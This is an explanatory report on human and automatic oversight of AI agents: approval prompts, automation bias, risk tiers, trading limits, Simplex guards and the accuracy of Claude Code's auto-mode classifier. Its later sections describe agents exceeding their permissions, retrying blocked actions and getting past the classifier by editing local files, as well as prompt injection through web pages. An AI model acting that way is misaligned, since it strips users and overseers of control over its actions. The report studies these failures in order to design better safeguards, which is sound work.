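Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned their skills by running them manually, which later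 operators would not have done.

### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People who had relied on the automation then took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a solution to passively receiving one.

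Someone who approves every action is in the loop in this report's sense, because nothing happens without them. But Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop work. The reviewer has authority over the action but has not done the thinking that led to it.

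Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing work between person and computer. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. They cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies. The task was a simple game, but the result fits the observation that Claude Code's users take more interest in plans than in single commands.

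People need time to regain awareness, and a fast system may not leave them enough. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need around 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and up to 40 to stabilise it fully. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 400 metres in 15 seconds.

In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when it fails. Gouraud (2017) attributes this to two causes. People become less vigilant the longer they watch for rare signals, and they become complacent when they trust a reliable system and check it less carefully. A break may restore vigilance, but it gives a complacent reviewer no reason to trust the system less. Complacency could also explain why Anthropic's testers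 missed so much at the start of their sessions, though the experiment did not measure trust.

### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias is easier to measure in medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's judgement with and without advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

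*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm in a trial of another AI system for pathologists. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations (0.6%), and it improved more often than it fell.

These percentages are hard to compare because both count all cases, including those in which the AI was right. A very accurate AI will rarely mislead anyone, even if doctors accept everything it suggests. To measure automation bias itself, researchers need to know how often people accept wrong advice, so some experiments supply it on purpose. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

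The 7% also comes from experts who made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. Someone who approves an agent's command has usually formed no view of what the command should be, and so has nothing to compare it with.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so people take shortcuts. For example, developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge needed to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it.

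Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could weaken later reviews further, a danger Bainbridge did not face. If developers count a tired person's approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve.

The proposed remedies address both the software and the reviewer's working conditions. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They could also assign approvals to someone who does not benefit from approving, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume.

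Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, much like Anthropic's experiment but as a routine test. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might avoid this, but only if planted errors are rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

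There is limited evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of general AI use, older automation research and developers' own accounts. One of the studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is quite different from supervising an agent. Anthropic found a decline within one session, but that may disappear after a night's sleep. To demonstrate a lasting loss, researchers would have to test the same reviewers over months, with and without agents.

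Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often partway through a longer plan. That difference is real, but people may still learn which actions deserve attention. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that explanations help only if reviewers still have the attention and knowledge to use them. The study by Hossain and colleagues supports both views, since better information more than halved the approval of malicious requests but left many undetected.

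### Should machines take over routine approval?

Anthropic concludes that if people approve nearly everything, a machine should handle routine approvals. Some users had reached the same view independently. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building a similar tool before auto mode existed. In his tool, a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Engineers hated answering the approval prompts, but Nuro considered it too dangerous to drop them altogether.

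Like defenders of automatic approval, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that does not require judgement, to save people's attention for decisions that do. The disagreement is over what happens to the person who receives only the remaining requests. Defenders of automatic approval can expect that person to be fresher and more attentive. Bainbridge's argument implies that they will be out of practice, because they no longer handle the easy cases that kept them familiar with the work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on) themselves, but a developer who sees such a request once a month may read it carefully and not understand it.

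None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger. Anthropic's testers saw many prompts, and Yan's participants did no technical work that they could get out of practice at. Willison would rather depend less on either kind of approval and run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a wrong approval matters less.

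## Which actions should wait for a person?

Reviewers miss many of the dangerous actions they see in approval prompts, and every prompt takes time. Designers therefore have to choose the few actions worth delaying for a person's answer. How useful that answer is depends partly on how the system handles the request.

### An approval request, step by step

Suppose an agent clearing space on a full server writes a command to delete a folder of old backups. The harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, has a rule that deletions need approval. It holds the command and saves the state of the task so the agent can resume from the same point.

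The harness then shows a reviewer the command and whatever they need to judge it, such as the user's original request, the contents of the folder, the date someone last opened it and whether another copy exists. The Singapore Consensus and its companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) mention LangChain's software for building agents, which lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject an action. Here the reviewer might edit the command so that it moves the backups to cheaper storage.

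The harness records the reviewer's name, answer and reason, along with the exact command and the time. It then runs the command, or drops it and sends the refusal and the reason to the agent. The reason helps the agent as well as later investigators. An agent that learns only that its command failed may write a different command with the same effect. If it reads "these are the only copies", it knows to look for space elsewhere.

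An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw, and it should expire. If a reviewer approves deleting a folder and a colleague starts using it an hour later, the approval is out of date. If the agent can edit a script after a person approves running it, the code that runs may not be the code that person reviewed.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe much the same sequence. They know of no commonly adopted protocol for how the agent pauses, what the reviewer sees and how work resumes, so for now each developer has to settle these details alone.

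### When nobody answers

The simplest default is to refuse. If nobody answers within half an hour, the harness cancels the deletion and the server stays full. This suits any action that can be skipped with little harm.

Going ahead without an answer, as in Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level of automation, treats silence as consent. This makes sense only if waiting is more dangerous than acting and people can undo the action afterwards. Attackers can also easily exploit it by timing a malicious request for three in the morning or burying it among hundreds of others.

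Some systems need a safe state because they can neither act without an answer nor safely stop where they are. A robotaxi that gets no answer at a junction should find a place to pull over. An agent halfway through moving a database should return to the last consistent copy before it waits.

The right default can depend on which action is waiting. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for banks. In its example, an email, apparently from a client, requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent flags the email as a suspected impersonation, with a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment. Because the case has medium severity, the work stops until an analyst countersigns.

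But here the action waiting for approval is the protective one. If the payment goes out while the analyst is at lunch, refusing by default causes the loss. It would be better to hold the payment at once, since a hold is easy to lift, and ask the analyst whether to release it. The design stores pending approvals and deadlines but has no rule for what happens when a deadline passes.

### Enforcing the request outside the agent

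A developer could instruct the agent to ask before it deletes anything. That will usually work, but a language model can misread the instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or act on a malicious document that says the user has already agreed. If the harness holds each delete command until a person approves it, these failures can't cause an unapproved deletion, provided that the agent has no other way to run the command.

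Luo and Leon-Garcia built a small prototype with a layer of ordinary software between the agents and their tools. They ran three applications 50 times each, and in half of the runs they showed every agent all the tools, including those it had no permission to use. The logs of those runs record 56, 45 and 86 proposed actions outside the agents' permissions in the three applications, and the layer blocked every one. The prototype shows that the mechanism can work, but Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present it as a security test. A script stood in for the reviewer and approved everything, so the runs provide no evidence about human judgement. The layer also checks only the actions that pass through it, so an agent that finds a database password in a file may be able to connect to the database directly.

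Agents can also choose to ask for help, and Bengio and colleagues report that agents do so more often as tasks become more complex. This is useful when an instruction is ambiguous. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, so the system still needs fixed rules about which actions must wait for a person.

### A rule for placing oversight points

Asking is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

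ask when p × d × L × (1 − r) > C

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, and *r* is the share of that loss that people can later undo. Without a reviewer, the expected permanent loss is p × L × (1 − r). A reviewer who catches a harmful action with probability *d* prevents a fraction *d* of this loss. *C* is the loss from asking and waiting.

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a folder contains something vital, and losing it would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $100. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, asking reduces the expected loss by $13.60. If asking costs $5, the agent should ask. But if a backup could restore 95% of the value, asking would save only 68 cents, and the agent should go ahead without asking. At these figures, the agent should ask only when people can undo less than about 63%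 of the loss.

| Situation | Expected permanent loss | Share the reviewer catches | Value of asking | Ask, at a cost of $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing can be undone | $100 | 13.6% | $13.60 | Yes |
| 95% can be undone | $5 | 13.6% | $0.68 | No |
| Nothing can be undone, better-informed reviewer | $100 | 50% | $50 | Yes |
| Nothing can be undone, but a guard checks first | $11 | 5% | $0.57 | No |

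In this example, the backup reduces the expected loss by $95, seven times as much as the reviewer does. The last row assumes that the guard misses 11% of the dangerous commands, as Claude Code's auto mode did, and that the reviewer catches about 5% of those, as the testers did. At those rates, asking a person after the guard is worth $5 only if the possible loss exceeds about $880,000. In the original case, a reviewer with enough context to catch half of what the guard misses would just justify the cost.

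The reviewer's time is usually a small part of *C*. Twenty seconds of someone who costs $90 an hour comes to 50 cents. Most of the rest comes from delay, which for a robotaxi includes holding up the traffic behind it. *C* should also include the loss from harmless actions that reviewers refuse by mistake. Even when an action can be undone, the work of undoing it counts as permanent loss, such as the day engineers spend restoring a folder. A backup is only useful if someone notices the mistake before the backup expires.

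The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the value of asking in the first row would fall to $1.36, and asking would no longer be worth the cost. The rule is therefore better for ranking actions than for deciding close cases. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single loss would ruin the company. In that case, the company should ask even if the value of asking is slightly below the cost.

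### How one prompt weakens another

The rule treats each request separately, but the same reviewer answers all of them. If an extra prompt tires the reviewer or encourages them to click by habit, it lowers *d* for every other action. Let *h* be the expected permanent loss from the additional action, and *H* the total for the actions already under review. The net benefit of adding the prompt is then

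d after × h − (d before − d after) × H − C

Suppose a reviewer checks ten actions a day, each with an expected loss of $100, and catches 17% of the harmful ones. The reviews prevent $170 of expected loss a day. The team then adds prompts for 60 minor actions a day with an expected loss of $5 each, which brings the total under review to $1,300. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the reviewer answers seven times as many prompts but prevents only $65 of expected loss. The extra prompts increase the overall loss if the catch rate drops below about 13%, even before counting the cost of the extra reviews.

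The 17% and 5% are the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers early and late in their sessions. Yan's experiment suggests that adding prompts doesn't always weaken the existing ones, but a team that adds some should measure whether people catch the most dangerous actions as often as before.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Few organisations can estimate the chance of harm and the size of the loss for every action, so most sort actions into a few classes. Fatouros and colleagues use three tiers.

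| Tier | Examples | What the agent needs before it proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up a suspicious address, sorting alerts, writing a summary | Nothing |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, containment that people can reverse, drafting a report to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Actions that affect customers, bind the bank legally or are hard to reverse | Explicit approval by a named person, with a written justification |

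Changes to the agent's long-term memory belong at least in tier 2. Deleting a false note from memory is easy, but by then the agent may have relied on it in many decisions, as attackers who plant false information intend.

The design's weak point is that the main agent decides each action's tier, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility, and on how confident the agent is in its own finding. If the agent misunderstands the situation or an attacker deceives it, it may place a dangerous action in tier 1, where nobody will see it until afterwards. Ordinary software could assign the tier for most actions from a fixed list, and let the agent move an action only to a stricter tier.

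Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested the design. Their plan requires the agent to score at least 0.9 on a measure of classification accuracy that weights each tier equally. But putting a tier 3 action in tier 1 is far worse than the reverse, which only wastes an analyst's time. A better test would count the first kind of mistake separately.

The human oversight principle in the Singapore Consensus material similarly calls for human decisions at defined points, which designers choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Bengio and colleagues also cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, which lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. High stakes and irreversibility correspond to *L* and *r* in the rule above. Unusual behaviour is a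 sign that *p* is higher than normal. Limits set by the user are useful because users often know about losses that nobody else could estimate, such as the value of a private photograph.

Some actions may need closer supervision than approval provides. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with consequences outside the browser. On sensitive sites such as email, a person must actively watch it work. It also declines some high-risk tasks, which is useful because a tired or deceived reviewer cannot approve an action that the system never offers.

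### Plans, single actions and batches

A reviewer can approve a whole plan before work starts, each action as it comes up, or a group of similar actions. Each approach makes different mistakes easier to see.

| What the reviewer sees | Easiest to notice | Easiest to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The wrong goal or method | Steps that the plan leaves out or the agent changes later |
| A single action | The wrong file, recipient or amount | Harm that arises from several actions together |
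| A batch | One item that differs from the rest | A mistake that all the items share |

Claude Code's users seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, and correcting a plan takes little effort because the agent has not done the work yet. But an approved plan to "remove unused files" doesn't specify which files the agent will consider unused. The harness can compare each later action with the plan and ask for approval again if the agent departs from it, but this check is less useful when the plan is vague.

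Single approvals suit actions that are rare and hard to reverse, where the exact details matter. They are less useful against harm that builds up over several steps, as with the invoices in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

Batching approvals saves reviewers time. If an agent wants to delete 50 folders and each approval takes 20 seconds, approving them one at a time takes nearly 17 minutes. A reviewer could scan a single list showing each folder's size, last use and number of copies in perhaps three minutes. A folder that someone opened yesterday would stand out. But if the server does not record when people open files, all 50 folders may look equally unused, and the reviewer could approve every mistake at once. Batching also makes the earliest request wait for the last, so it is a poor fit for urgent work.

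A system can combine these methods. For example, the user approves the plan, the agent carries out the reversible steps by itself, and the harness stops it again before any irreversible step. Bengio and colleagues list plan review and batch review as tools but do not compare them, and the experiments described so far did not test which method catches the most planted errors.

### Widening autonomy in stages

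Many people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is roughly the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

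Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (in the loop) to stepping in when something looks wrong (on the loop). That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions may only reflect a different way of stopping the agent. Users who approve each action can stop it by refusing a prompt, while users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

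The interruption rates also don't show whether users stepped in before any harm was done. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that the longest stretches of work without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. That is longer than people could keep an effective watch in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, which was about half an hour.

Organisations can widen autonomy more deliberately by setting the stages beforehand. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements only as an agent shows that it is reliable. A medical pilot in Utah follows this pattern, allowing an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

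For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and up to the 500th patient a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which might mean 500 more.)

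The pilot also limits what can go wrong. It is open only to adults, excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and restricts the AI to treatments approved in advance. A patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream the next day, so a daily review can still prevent much of the harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the plan, so the company cannot widen the AI's role on its own.

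### What a good record leaves out

A good record at one stage is only limited evidence for the next. If the AI makes no serious error in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no error. This upper limit is 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

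Rare cases are the bigger problem. Suppose that one patient in a thousand has another disease that looks like acne in a photograph. The chance that none of the first 500 patients has it is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The AI could then pass through both early stages without being tested on the kind of case it gets wrong. If physicians later check a random 5% of prescriptions (an invented figure), they would review, on average, only one such case per 20,000 prescriptions.

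The Utah Department of Commerce sets stricter conditions for another pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews certain psychiatric medicines. Physicians must review the first 250 requests before the renewals are issued and agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They then review the next 1,000 after the renewals are issued, with more than 99% agreement required, before the pilot moves to reviewing a random sample each month. With 1,250 cases reviewed, the chance of never seeing a type of patient who makes up one in a thousand cases falls to 29%.

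Agreement thresholds at least make progress depend on performance as well as on the number of patients. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the Nolla system's recommendations, which would not meet Legion's first threshold. The two tasks are different, though. Doctors may reasonably disagree about which of two acne creams to try first, which is much less serious than missing a disease, but a single percentage counts both equally. The percentage may also be too high if physicians see the AI's answer before forming their own.

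An AI's record can also encourage people to trust it with tasks the record does not cover. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello warns that one approved use of AI in medicine can quickly lead to many more. Utah began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews common prescriptions, and by October the state had allowed Nolla's AI to write new ones. Between those approvals, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Renewing a medicine a doctor has already chosen requires no diagnosis, so even a perfect record of renewals is little evidence of how well an AI would write first prescriptions. The same caution applies when a company replaces the model, because the record covers only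 the old model's work.

Reviewers can look for rare cases instead of waiting for them, for example by choosing unusual patients for the weekly sample or testing the AI on photographs of diseases that resemble acne. Legion's pilot also requires the AI always to hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks, however good the record is. These rules cover only the dangers that someone thought to list, and the AI has to recognise the danger unless the patient asks for a clinician.

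## What can check an action when there is no time to ask?

A trading program can send thousands of orders while a reviewer reads one, and a car about to crash cannot wait for a reviewer. In such cases, an automatic guard has to allow or block each action. The simplest guards compare a number with a limit. Guards that predict what an action will lead to, or use an AI model to judge whether the user would want the action, are more flexible but harder to trust.

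### Fixed limits

A company might give an agent a prepaid card with $200 on it, or limit it to 20 emails an hour. The agent can still order the wrong part or write to the wrong person, but it can't spend $5,000 or quickly email every customer. Because these limits don't depend on what the agent is trying to do, engineers can test them thoroughly. For the same reason, the card will block a $250 purchase that the company needs.

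Narrow permissions work in a similar way. If the agent's account can read the backups on a server but not delete them, the agent can't delete them however it words the command. Rules that match the text of a command are weaker. For example, the command "git push" sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command if an option comes between the two words.

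American law requires stockbrokers to use fixed limits. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers whose own or customers' orders go directly to an exchange. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

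Orders need a limit on their total value as well as a limit on each order. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders of $9,000 each. A limit of $10,000 per order lets all of them through, for a total of $9 million. Adding a limit of $1 million on the total blocks the 112th order and every one after it.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so a customer whose program is losing money cannot switch them off. Under the rule, the broker sets the thresholds and must review the controls at least once a year. The rule was already in force in 2012, when a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million, so the legal duty does not ensure that a broker's checks work.

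### Pausing a market

Each broker's checks cover only the orders that pass through that broker. If many programs sell the same stock at once, each can stay within its limits while the price collapses. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) traces the American remedy, called limit up-limit down, to the market disruption of 6 May 2010, now known as the flash crash. (The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission.)

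The mechanism sets a price band around each stock. According to the LULD Plan, the band is centred on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, it extends 5% either way for most of the day. If the average is $25, nobody can trade the stock below $23.75 or above $26.25.

If the price falls until the lowest offer to sell is $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. Fifteen seconds is too short for much human thought, but the pause gives people time to find out whether the fall reflects news or a malfunction.

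The band moves with the price, so it catches jumps but misses slow slides. A stock that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays within about 4% of its five-minute average, so it could lose 45% of its value in an hour without triggering a pause. A guard on an agent's spending has the same gap if it compares each day's spending only with that of the days just before it.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

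Fixed limits ignore the situation. A speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour would prevent many crashes but make a car uselessly slow on an empty motorway. Runtime assurance is more flexible. A guard watches a system while it runs and intervenes only when the system is close to danger. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this kind of arrangement for aircraft.

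In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. The system then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

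A moving machine needs a different check, because nobody can compare a steering command with a known right answer. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead. It has a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Call the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety *R*. The switching rule, which *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes for one time step, is then

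if the predicted next state is in R, use the capable controller's command; otherwise, use the simple controller's

If the machine starts in *R*, it stays there, because every command that the switch allows leads to another state in *R*, and from any state in *R* the simple controller can reach safety without leaving the set. This holds for any capable controller, including a neural network or a person. In one of Sha's examples, a patient presses a button for more painkiller after surgery, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

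On the Boeing 777, the capable controller is software written for that aircraft, and the secondary one uses the older, simpler control rules of the 747. Under Sha's principle, the new software should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the old rules could handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the automatic system that keeps military jets from hitting the ground. Its simple controller is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

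### When the car has to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary truck. The simple controller only brakes. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres a second every second. The distance the car needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 37.3 metres

The guard checks ten times a second, and the car travels two metres between checks. At 39.5 metres from the truck, the capable controller proposes to keep the car's speed. The guard allows the command because the car would be 37.5 metres away at the next check, which is just enough room to stop. At 37.5 metres, the same command would take the car to 35.5 metres, which is too close to stop, so the guard brakes immediately.

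| Guard and road | Distance when the guard brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard predicts the next position, dry road | 37.5 metres | The car stops 0.2 metres short of the truck |
| Guard checks only the present position, dry road | 35.5 metres | The car hits the truck at 17 km/h |
| Guard predicts the next position but does not know the road is wet | 37.5 metres | The car hits the truck at 51 km/h |

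In the second row, the guard switches only after the car has left *R*, which is one check too late. In the third row, the switch works as designed, but the wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², and the car would have needed 70.7 metres to stop. Engineers could set the guard for a wet road at all times, but it would then take over almost twice as early as necessary on dry roads, making the capable controller less useful.

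The guarantee therefore depends on how well the engineers know *R*, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this dependence as the main constraint on safe switching. The engineers can work out *R* in advance, which makes the check fast but often too cautious, or have the guard compute it as the machine runs, which takes more processing power. The guard also needs accurate sensors and a correct prediction of the next state. Damage can make that prediction wrong, and Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may leave the original design unsuited to the machine. The capable controller must also be unable to corrupt or delay the simple one.

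### Why software tasks are harder

Nobody knows *R* for the agent clearing space on a server. The next state depends on every program that uses the disk, and no short equation predicts how deleting a folder will affect them. Safety also depends on facts not stored on the server, such as whether a colleague still needs the files. No simple controller can recall an email or reverse a payment the way brakes stop a car.

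Parts of the method carry over. If the harness runs the agent on a disposable copy of the server, the simple controller can recover from anything the agent does there by discarding the copy. The switch then has to block only actions that reach the outside world. Sha's sorting example also applies to tasks whose results software can check. An agent that reformats a document could work unsupervised if another program confirms that it changed no words. But many tasks, including most of those people give to agents, have no such check, because whether a result is good depends on what the user meant.

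### A model as guard

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model, called the classifier, to judge what the user meant. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of checks, starting with the user's fixed rules. The harness then allows actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, because developers can usually inspect and reverse those edits. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.

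The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could hide instructions. Without this information, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job that is.

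To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is meant to err on the side of blocking. The classifier reasons at length and decides again only if the first stage would block the action. In Anthropic's first published tests, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But across 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

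In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

Auto mode should never allow some actions, even if the user asks for them. These "hard denies" include sending private code or passwords outside the organisation. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can lift a less strict "soft deny" with a specific request, such as "force-push this branch", but not with a general one, such as "clean up the repo".

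Even a hard deny is a sentence that a model interprets, so it can't guarantee that an action is never allowed. Users who want a firm barrier can write a deny rule, which blocks matching commands before they reach the classifier. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is less reliable, because the harness shortens long conversations and may drop the message.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. These limits catch an agent that keeps trying to get past the same block, and one that mixes blocked attempts with harmless commands. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The harness also blocks an action when the classifier gives no verdict, for example because its answer is unreadable.

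### How often the classifier misses

In the tests below, auto mode's miss rate ranges from 7% to 81%, depending mainly on the kind of action.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' agents that overreached, from Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
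| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Vague instructions, spring 2026, all actions | 81% | 20% |
| Vague instructions, spring 2026, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70% | 32% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks had guided the improvements, so the attacks that Apollo kept secret are a better test. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the secret attacks, the new one missed about 8%.

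Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and auto mode had the lower rate at every other level of severity too. But the comparison could be misleading if Anthropic's safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other.

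A test of prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent, gives only limited evidence of how well the classifier works. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against the newest models was only 0.09%, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to stop.

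### The test with 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the hardest cases for auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, and left many of them vague about which items the agent could touch. The user's items were next to similar ones that were not the user's. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them targeted items outside the user's permission. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 actions, or 81%.

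The classifier never reviewed 51 of the 115, because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the usual command for deleting an item was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the items. The test environment exaggerates this problem, since editing a local list would not normally delete anything from cloud storage. But many companies control their servers through such files, and an edit to one can have serious effects once another program applies it. The classifier reviewed 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70%.

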